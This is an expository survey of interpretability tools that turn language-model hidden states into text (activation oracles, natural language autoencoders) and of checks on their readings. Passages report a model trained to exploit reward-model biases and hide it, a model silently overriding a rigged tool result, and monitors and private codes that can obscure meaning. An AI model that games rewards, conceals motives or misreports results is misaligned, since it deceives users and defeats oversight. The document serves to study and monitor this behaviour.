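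In untrained patching, the model has never learned to read a middle-layer state in the place of a word. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, addresses this weakness by training an explainer on states whose content researchers already know. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the model under study first reads a control prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, that puts some attribute into its states. Another language model writes questions and answers about that attribute. The explainer then receives the states and a question, and is trained to give the answer.

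Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted explainers that could also answer questions unlike those in their training. They used 64,000 LatentQA examples, 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts, and 600,000 examples in which the oracle has to write out the words just before or after the states it receives. The states came from 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each state $v$ to the oracle's own state $h$ at a placeholder token:

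$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The added vector always has the same length as $h$, which removes the need to search for a good scale. Kharlapenko and colleagues did that search for untrained self-explanation.

All of this training minimizes the same loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a \mid v, q)\right]$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ the recorded answer. The answers come from the text, and nothing checks whether the state contains them. The loss is lowest when the explainer's probabilities equal the actual frequency of each answer among similar states.

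Suppose a state encodes only that a user is Scandinavian, and that 50% of such users in the training data are Swedish, 30% Norwegian and 20% Danish. A perfectly trained explainer that samples its answers will name each nationality at those rates. It will be wrong 62% of the time, and its wrong answers will sound just like its right ones. "Scandinavian" would accurately describe the state, but training discourages that answer if the training answers always name a country.

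Real oracles behave much like this. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong, and that the oracles answer even when their confidence is low because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles on LatentQA data and found that simple rewordings moved the oracles' scores by about 10 points in either direction. One rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle invented a motive involving memorable brand names. The researchers think their use of a single narrow dataset made both problems worse.

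### Learning from experiments on the model

The correct answer can also come from an experiment on the model. Li, Guo and colleagues trained explainers on three tasks: describing what a sparse autoencoder feature responds to, predicting what the model would output after activation patching, and predicting whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". The labels for the last two tasks record what the model did, so the explainer can't score well just by describing the text.

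They also tested whether a model explains itself better than another model does. The table gives scores out of 100. The first two rows are about Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen3-8B as the other explainer, and the last two reverse these roles.

| Task | The model itself | The other model | The model itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Describing whole hidden states | 50 | 21 | 43 |
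| Predicting the result of patching | 64 | 54 | 5 |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint | 83 | 58 | 9 |

Each model explained itself best and needed less data to do so. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on feature descriptions, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

Li, Guo and colleagues call this advantage privileged access, but for hidden states it seems to come mostly from similar coordinates. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, described Llama-3.1-8B's features and states about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 13 on whole states when it had to learn the conversion between the two models' coordinates during training, and 34 when the researchers fitted the conversion beforehand.

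The explainer reads only text in the hint task, so coordinates can't explain that result. A more likely reason is that a model with nearly the same weights can work out what it would have answered without the hint.

### Learning to rebuild the state

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need labels for the content of its states. Its verbalizer turns a hidden state $h$ into an explanation $z$ of a few short paragraphs, and its reconstructor produces a vector $R(z)$ from $z$ alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimize the squared distance between this vector and the original:

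$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right]$$

They rescale all states to length 1 and report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

This is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average state $\bar h$, and 1 if it rebuilds every state perfectly.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study. When the researchers trained directly from these copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 read text passages and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training on these lists brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for explanations that lead to good reconstructions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing moves from its starting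 style.

The verbalizer isn't given a question, so it has one less cue around which it could build a false answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that its unprompted statement that a model takes the user to be Russian is therefore stronger evidence than a "yes" from an oracle that was asked whether the model does.

#### Reconstruction doesn't require truth

A false statement can still help reconstruct a state. For example, if a state comes from a text about the Korean court, naming a particular king in the explanation may lead the reconstructor to produce a vector typical of such texts. This would lower the loss even if the source text never mentions him. The central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that a successful reconstruction shows that the explanation is enough to identify the state, but not that it describes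 the state correctly.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a more general version. If the explainer swaps "dog" and "cat" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it rebuilds the state, every reconstruction stays the same, but every statement about dogs is now about cats. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that a human reader will understand the explanations correctly.

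In practice, autoencoders don't seem to rely much on such private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the variance explained dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor must use mostly the ordinary meaning of the words. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in an autoencoder for Gemma-3-12B but not in one for Qwen2.5-7B.

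But even without a private code, a high reconstruction score is little evidence that an explanation is true. Denamganaï cites a July 2026 experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an autoencoder that started out making implausible claims reached nearly the same score as a standard one, though a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. The plausibility of ordinary explanations must therefore come largely from the summaries used at the start, which Claude wrote with access to the text.

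### How much do the explanations invent?

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, shows an explanation of a model's state from a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit. The explanation quotes "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the couplet. Readers can easily catch errors like this by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model is planning that way.

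Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore studied the claims that they could check. They ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each claim about the input and judge it. False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Three patterns stood out:

- Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details. On a text about Korean historical records, the explanation got the subject right but named a source that the text didn't mention.
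- True claims were more likely to recur when the researchers explained the states at the preceding tokens.
- Deleting a true claim from an explanation made the reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one.

The last pattern suggests that the reconstructor could be used to check claims, but the differences were too noisy to settle individual ones. Deleting a false claim related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, as we would expect if near misses help identify the state. The reconstructor is therefore least useful for catching false claims that are related to the text, which are also the hardest to notice.

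Recurrence across neighboring states is also limited evidence that a claim is true, because those states contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer reads all of them. A habitual error could therefore recur as reliably as a true claim.

Outside Anthropic, Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report informal experiments on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. When they gave the verbalizer sparse autoencoder features instead of hidden states, it sometimes described them reasonably well. When they gave the reconstructor existing feature labels, the vectors it produced almost never resembled the features. The reconstructor may work well only on text in its own verbalizer's style.

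#### Replications on open models

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's recipe to train autoencoders for three open models and also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. A language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

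| Model under study | Anthropic's release | Retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | – | – |

These percentages don't measure how often the explanations make false statements about the state, because an explanation may correctly report what the model expects to come next, and the judge would count this as unsupported if the source text didn't imply it. Still, many of the errors are clear. For the sentence "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", the Qwen explanation correctly said that the sentence gives someone's real name, but it offered the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the invented surnames end in "ell", like Grizzell, so the state may have contained part of the spelling and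 the verbalizer guessed the rest.

The explanations were also useful. Given only the explanation, a language model classified the source text correctly 79% to 86% of the time for the released autoencoders. It picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Unlike Anthropic, Lek and colleagues found that invention increased during training, by up to 11 percentage points. The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. Better reconstruction did not make the explanations more truthful in either case.

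Flow-NLA, in the last column, is their partial remedy. It is meant to address a gap in the usual reward. Suppose a state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the explanation reveals that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best single guess does not improve, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

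Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state to denoise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as right. With this reward, explanations remained about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims, though most claims were still unsupported. The reward still doesn't check claims against the text. Lek and colleagues decided against such a check because it would favor what the text contains over what can be recovered from the state.

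### Telling a true account from a near miss

Explanations used to monitor a model must rule out false accounts that resemble the true one. Denamganaï tested this on about 95 real conversations for each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions with one or two details changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A monitor then ranked the accounts using only the explanation of one hidden state.

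The score measures how much the evidence helps a monitor identify the true account. It is 0% if the monitor does no better than with an explanation from another conversation, and 100% if it always ranks the true account first. When the other accounts came from different conversations, monitors of the Qwen autoencoder scored 58% to 74%. When the other accounts were near misses, a language model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same language model scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

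Other ways of reading the state didn't close this gap. The monitor scored 19% with an activation oracle's answer and at most 7% with the logit lens's top 30 tokens. The oracle answered only one general question. A question about trademarks might have revealed more, but it could also have suggested the answer.

Lek and colleagues seem more optimistic. They compared each text's explanation with the explanation of a closely related text for which some question had a different answer. For example, the answer to "Who lent the book?" differs between "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the first few hundred training steps, the correct answer was typically about 3 to 11 times as probable given the text's own explanation as given the other text's.

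This is compatible with Denamganaï's result, because most of their questions were about general properties such as topic, sentiment and tense, and a reader can answer those correctly from an explanation with wrong details. The average also doesn't show how well explanations convey who did what to whom, which token lists fail to express.

### Does an explainer add anything to the input text?

A correct description may contain only what a person could learn by reading the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this for LatentQA with six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. An explainer that read states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 64% correctly on average. The same model, given only the text, also answered 64% correctly. For Ministral-8B, the explainer scored 61% and the text-only model scored 68%.

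They then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the states at layer 15, and gave the imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, which again averaged 64%. This shows that the questions can't distinguish an explainer that recovers the input text from one that reads the model's own conclusions, but it doesn't prove that the explainer works by recovering the text.

Their invented biographies are a better test, because only the model under study has learned the facts and the prompt contains only a name. When each person's attributes suited the name, the explainer gave the right home country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people before training the model, accuracy fell to 3%. The explainer had evidently been guessing the country from the name.

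#### Evidence that oracles go beyond the text

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test and got better results. The untrained model gave the right attribute about 5% of the time, while their oracles did so about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so the extra correct answers probably came from the states.

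The low scores may be partly due to the models studied. They answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to chance. The facts may therefore not have been firmly present in the states.

In another test, Gemma-2-9B models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. An oracle can sometimes report information that a reader could not get from the text alone, though it is usually wrong on these tests.

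#### The autoencoder researchers' reply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full input would probably do well on their tests. They use the tests to compare stages of training, not to show that autoencoders reveal something unique. They also argue that the verbalizer is less able than a text reader to draw new conclusions, because it sees only one state and not the whole conversation. They call this argument speculative and acknowledge that the verbalizer could still infer things that the state doesn't encode.

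The argument is reasonable for conclusions that depend on clues scattered through a long conversation. It doesn't help with facts already stored in the verbalizer, such as Michael Jordan's sport.

Their strongest evidence comes from an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and hide this. According to Anthropic, an automated auditor without access to the training data found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder, and in under 3% with other tools.

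The motive wasn't in the auditor's prompts, so a reader with only the text couldn't have found it there. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model and had the fictional study in its own weights, so its explanations may have come partly from those weights. The auditor still learns something about the model, but the explanations aren't evidence that a particular hidden state contained the motive.

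#### A fact about the model's own processing

Denamganaï also tested whether these methods could identify when a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. A second run without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the hidden state, but the autoencoder's explanations never mentioned the hint. A monitor recovered little of this information from those explanations, the oracle's output, or the logit lens's output.

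The probe succeeded, so the state contained the information and the explainers failed to report it. However, the probe was trained on that exact question. The explainers that Li, Guo and colleagues trained to predict the effect of a hint also did well, although they worked from the text rather than a hidden state. General training to describe states doesn't seem to teach an explainer to report why a model gave its answer.

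### Which layer should an explainer read?

Most natural language autoencoders read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used this depth for the Claude models in its main tests. The released versions read layer 41 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B and layer 53 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

The audit shows that this choice can hide a concept. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations from autoencoders at two-thirds depth often mentioned the model's quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the reward models behind them.

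Both autoencoders probably began as copies of the audited model, so both would have had the fictional study in their weights. Only the explanations from the earlier layer mentioned reward models, so they probably depended on something in that layer's states, not just the weights.

Oracles show a similar pattern. When Karvonen and colleagues used states from 75% depth instead of 50%, performance fell on all three tests of hidden knowledge but stayed about the same on simple classification questions. Accuracy on simple questions is therefore a poor guide to which layer will reveal subtler information.

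#### Early layers

There seems to be no published test of a natural language autoencoder on early layers. Karvonen and colleagues did test oracles on early layers, using classification questions. Accuracy held up at 33% and 66% of the model's depth, which training had not included, but was much worse at 0% and 10%. They suggest that early states may contain less of the relevant information, and that these states differ from the ones the oracle trained on, which began at 25%. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

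Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues' explainer averaged 64% for Llama over layers 1 to 15 of 32, and 61% at layer 15 alone. These scores may not show that explainers can read early layers, because the explainer received the states at every position in the text, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' classification test used a single state. Early states identify the words at their positions, so a full set of them amounts to a copy of the prompt, from which the explainer can answer using its own knowledge.

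An informative test would train an oracle on single states from the first tenth of the network and ask it about facts that the current word doesn't reveal. If the oracle still failed where a linear probe succeeded, the failure would be due to the oracle rather than to information missing from the state. For an autoencoder, a high reconstruction score at that depth would prove little, because an explanation that only named the current word might rebuild most of the state.

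## How do practitioners check whether a reading can be trusted?

Practitioners treat the reading as a guess and run a series of checks on it, starting with those that take the least effort. Most of these checks test only whether the hidden state contains the concept. Researchers can compare readings with outputs on many prompts to find out whether the model will output the concept, but they have to change the hidden state to find out whether the model uses it.

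| Check, in working order | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Write down the expected concept before looking | None by itself, but the later checks depend on it |
| Try the method at the same layer on cases with known answers | Content, or output if the known answer is the model's next token |
| Compare with shuffled states, random vectors and common tokens | Content |
| Compare with a reader that sees only the text | Content that the prompt doesn't give away |
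| Look for recurrence across positions and agreement between methods | Content, but only weakly |
| Change the state and compare with equally large random changes | Use |

### Write down the concept before looking

Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The lens ranked "steward" highly at several layers before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to "use this to draw firm conclusions".

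The doubt was reasonable, because "nurse", "hostess" or "wife" would probably have seemed just as meaningful. Someone who picks the word after seeing the lists has in effect tested every word they would have found meaningful.

Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens and a researcher reads the top ten at 20 layers and 30 positions, which makes 600 lists. If the lists were random, a given token would be in any one of them with probability 10/50,000, or 0.02%. The probability that it appears somewhere is

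$$1-(1-0.0002)^{600} \approx 11\%$$

If the researcher would have accepted any of 30 related words, each list has about a 0.6% chance of containing one, and the probability of at least one hit is

$$1-(1-0.006)^{600} \approx 97\%$$

A hit somewhere in the grid is then almost no evidence. But if the researcher names one layer and position in advance, even the 30-word list has only a 0.6% chance of a hit there, so it helps to write these down along with the word.

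Practitioners often use long word lists. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 15 English and 35 Chinese words for falsity and confusion, and looks for them in the Jacobian lens's top ten at 25 layers of Qwen3-8B, for every token the model writes. A 200-token answer gives 5,000 top-ten lists. With a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, that many random lists would contain about 17 hits. The study therefore reports the average number of hits at each layer rather than whether any hit occurred, which allows comparisons between results that use the same word list.

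*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known case of the same error. Neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained version of BERT, an older language model. Its weights were random, yet some directions in its hidden states correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

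### Try the method where the answer is known

A reading from layer 12 means little if the method doesn't work at that layer. The student's prompt allows a test of this, because the word after "actor:" is known to be "actress". If the lens doesn't show "actress" after "actor:" at the layers where it showed "steward" after "pilot:", that is a reason to distrust "steward".

Readings of intermediate concepts are harder to check, because researchers know what the reading should show only if the model really worked the concept out. They therefore use questions that the model answers correctly without writing out its reasoning, as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* recommends. The reviewer's team rebuilt Anthropic's tests for Qwen 3.6 27B, and the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. The reviewer suspects that either the team made a mistake or the model was too weak for the tasks, so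 the failures provide little evidence about the lens.

Practitioners can also build a test setting where the correct answers are known. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, generated stories and market scenes from templates, so that the correct content of every hidden state was known, and trained small natural language autoencoders on the states. In the market scenes, linear probes recovered some facts 55–72% of the time, but the explanations stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. A fact's absence from an explanation was therefore poor evidence that the hidden state lacked it.

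The known cases should include some where the concept is absent. With $d$ and $f$ again standing for how often the method shows a concept that is present and one that is absent, a reading multiplies the odds that the concept is present by

$$\frac{d}{f}$$

If a lens reports a concept $d = 60\%$ of the time when it is present and $f = 2\%$ of the time when it is absent, a report raises the concept's probability from 5% to 61%. With $f = 20\%$, the probability rises only to 14%. Published benchmarks such as pass@k measure $d$ but not $f$.

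### Measure how often the word appears anyway

The figures of 11% and 97% are based on treating each list as a separate random draw, but neighboring layers hold nearly the same state, so their lists overlap. If the 600 lists came in 60 blocks of ten identical lists, a given word would appear somewhere only 1.2% of the time, but whenever it did, it would appear ten times, so ten appearances would be no stronger evidence than one.

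A lens may also favor common words or fragments at some layers, related words tend to appear together, and words connected with the prompt's topic appear more often than others. These effects can raise or lower the chance of a hit, so researchers have to measure that chance. They can run the same lens over the same layers of unrelated prompts of similar length and count how often the word appears.

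*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), a study of probes that predict whether a model's answer is right, shows how to turn such counts into a probability. It repeats the analysis 100 times with shuffled labels and another 100 times with random directions. If $b$ of $R$ repetitions give a result at least as large as the real one, the estimated probability of getting it by chance is

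$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

If the word appeared as prominently in 3 of 100 unrelated prompts, $p$ would be about 4%. With 100 prompts, $p$ can't fall below about 1%.

Practitioners can compare a reading with several controls, each of which rules out a different explanation for it. Random vectors show what the method returns when there is nothing to read, and states from other prompts show what it returns for ordinary text. Words of similar frequency show whether the method favors common tokens, a bias that explains why one version of the Jacobian lens seemed to succeed on GPT-2. *The Dead Salmons* also recommends running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If the method still finds the concept there, it can't be detecting something the model learned.

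The most useful comparison is often a nearly identical prompt. The student could have tried "man: man, king: king, actor: actor, pilot:". If "steward" still appeared, it would probably have come from "pilot" rather than from the change of gender.

Gurnee and colleagues made a comparison like this when they told Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the Jacobian lens partway through the word "crookedly". In tests of this kind, the target concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it, which shows that the prompt put "orange" into the state. But merely mentioning the concept could bring it up almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it, so much of the effect may come from the mention rather than the instruction to concentrate.

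#### A baseline for whole explanations

For natural language autoencoders, Dingeto compares each reconstruction with the wrong states as well as the right one. If $c$ is the cosine similarity with the right state and $c_0$ the average similarity with mismatched ones, the corrected score is

$$\tilde r = \frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

If mismatched states have an average similarity of 0.6, a similarity of 0.9 becomes a corrected score of 0.75. Anthropic's autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on web text, so its explanations depend on the particular state each one describes.

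A good reconstruction score doesn't make the individual claims trustworthy. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because when a topic was certainly in the state, a related test detected it only 28% of the time. But the reconstructions held up under paraphrasing and failed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the score mostly reflects the general subject of the text.

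### Give the same question to a reader of the text

A reading can pass all these comparisons and still give no information beyond what the prompt provides. To check for this, researchers give another language model the text without the hidden state and ask it the same question. This check matters because, in the study with invented biographies, an explainer often guessed a person's country from the name.

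*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to explanations of why models behave as they do. An AI agent looked for odd behavior in ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model misdescribed the output in 1 of 30.

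Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change a behavior, either from the transcript alone or with the help of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for Gemma or Qwen3-8B, and the results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

The tools sometimes supplied useful facts and sometimes misled the predictor. They usually described both the thing edited and the behavior without connecting the two. When an edit did change the behavior, such a connection appeared in the autoencoder's output only 0.6% of the time.

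Similar tools have helped in audits of models that researchers trained to hide something, where the transcript reveals less. A reading can also be true when a text-only reader does equally well, since the same information can be in both the text and the model's internal state.

### Look for recurrence and agreement

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when an autoencoder repeats it at neighboring tokens. Repetition is stronger evidence when the states have less in common, so it helps to reword the prompt or reorder its facts and check whether the concept reappears.

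Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose a concept initially seems 10% likely to be present, and each method names it in 60% of the cases that contain it and 10% of those that don't. One positive reading raises the probability to 40%. A second raises it to 80% if the methods' mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 40% if they always make the same mistakes.

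The reviewer of Anthropic's paper thinks agreement between the Jacobian lens and a natural language autoencoder is some evidence that a reading can be trusted, but expects the two methods to be correlated because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space.

#### Using agreement to find failures

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between language models to find where automated explanations go wrong. It deals with labels for sparse autoencoder features rather than descriptions of whole hidden states, but both lack a ground truth to check against. Three language models each describe a feature from texts on which it is active, and the system groups phrases that mean the same thing. If each model writes one phrase, the agreement score is 1 when all three match and 0.33 when only two do.

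Human experts then diagnose the features in three steps:

1. Compare similar features to see whether they divide one concept arbitrarily. One feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a feature of its own.
2. Check whether the descriptions match the texts on which the feature is active.
3. If they don't, decide whether the describers missed a pattern of spelling or of context, or whether the feature has no pattern to describe.

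Three experts each spent about two hours labeling a sample of features, and a classifier extended their labels to all 16,384 from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. By these labels, the descriptions were good for 45–51% of the features. Most failures were features with no coherent pattern, so better descriptions wouldn't have helped.

Diagnoses of single features were much less reliable. Kim and colleagues compared them with labels that one author had given 233 features with help from Claude. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights every category equally and is 1 for a perfect match. Fixed thresholds on automatic scores reached 0.36, single experts 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts combined 0.62. The classifier was the weak point, since the experts' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the labels from the classifier scored 0.23 to 0.29. Under the automatic thresholds, 58% of the patternless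 features had also counted as well explained.

#### When agreement misleads

Agreement can mislead, as the "sta" feature shows. Explanations of the two features could each be accurate, and the arbitrary split became apparent only when an expert compared them. Language models may also share biases, so three of them can miss the same thing. Kim and colleagues add the automatic scores for this reason, although one of the three describers also does much of the scoring.

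Reading an agreed description before the evidence can also influence the person checking it. One expert read the description "missing" before the texts, searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description. The expert noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" only later. Kim and colleagues advise reading the evidence first, and the two experts who did so didn't have this problem.

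Agreement is least informative when researchers have trained two models to agree. In Dingeto's template experiments, the explainer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording as a private code. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of claims that mattered for reconstruction in the places where the code occurred fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to matter. An independent reconstructor is therefore a better check than one trained with the explainer.

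### Change the state

If the concept still appears after these checks, a causal test can show whether the model uses it. The researcher predicts a specific new output, alters the concept in the model's activations, and compares the result with that of a random change of the same size at the same layer and position. The comparison is needed because a large enough change in any direction can alter the output.

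But random directions are an easy comparison to beat. In a state with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction the model uses, so it barely overlaps with any concept. A harder comparison uses the direction of another real concept, such as a person who isn't mentioned in the sentence.

The test should also distinguish using a concept from just saying its name. Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" to the states of a user's message, then started Claude's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought. Claude named lightning when identifying the thought, but not earlier in the reply. If the direction merely pushed Claude to say the word, "lightning" should have appeared elsewhere too.

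To check a reading of a middle step, practitioners can compare swapping that step with swapping the answer directly. When the reviewer's team tried this on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. The reviewer thinks the questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are related. Swapping France may partly swap Paris too, so the experiment doesn't show that Qwen used the middle step.

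### Three autoencoder readings followed to a test

#### The planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the start of a couplet. At the line break that followed, the autoencoder's explanation kept mentioning a rabbit, as if the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor $R$ turned the old text $z$ and the new text $z'$ into vectors, and they added the difference to the model's state:

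$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = R(z') - R(z)$$

At steering strengths of $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole state with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The plan in Opus 4.6 may therefore be mainly in another layer, or spread over several tokens.

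The test supports a use claim, but the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the added vector might just make that word more likely. A related experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token and steered with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. Making the word "penalty" more likely wouldn't explain this result. However, the original behavior is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

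#### The misreported tool result

In a test before Opus 4.6's release, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that result.

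The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. Both the early answer and the tool's result influenced the final number, but the early answer influenced it more.

The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, using a method that doesn't depend on the autoencoder's prose. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph is weaker support for this conclusion, because features for the digits of a number can't show whether the model noticed a discrepancy or planned to deceive.

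#### The unexpected Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations named the language of the reply well before the model used it and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

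This pattern led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, which would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight clues. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The discovery strongly supports the hypothesis because the examples existed independently of the explanations. But it is evidence about where the behavior came from, not about what any one hidden state contains. The researchers would have to train a model without the examples to show that they caused the switching, and change the state before "vodka" to show that it affected the reply.

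### When a causal test misleads

A test that changes a model's internal state can suggest that the model uses a concept when it normally doesn't. Suppose a later component adds $\max(0, x-10)$ to a token's score, and $x$ never rises above 3 in real text. A researcher who pushes $x$ to 15 raises the score by 5, although the component adds nothing on real text. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the changed state within the range seen in real text, trying several strengths of change, and checking that the model still writes sensibly and answers unrelated questions as before.

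Small changes can mislead as well. *The Dead Salmons* warns that patching only part of a state can activate a pathway that the model wasn't using. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for French texts and −1 for German ones, but later layers don't use it. The second affects the output, but is always 0. A researcher replaces a German state's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of a French state. This changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the nonzero second coordinate changes the output. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to tell the languages apart. Patching the entire state would have exposed the error, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

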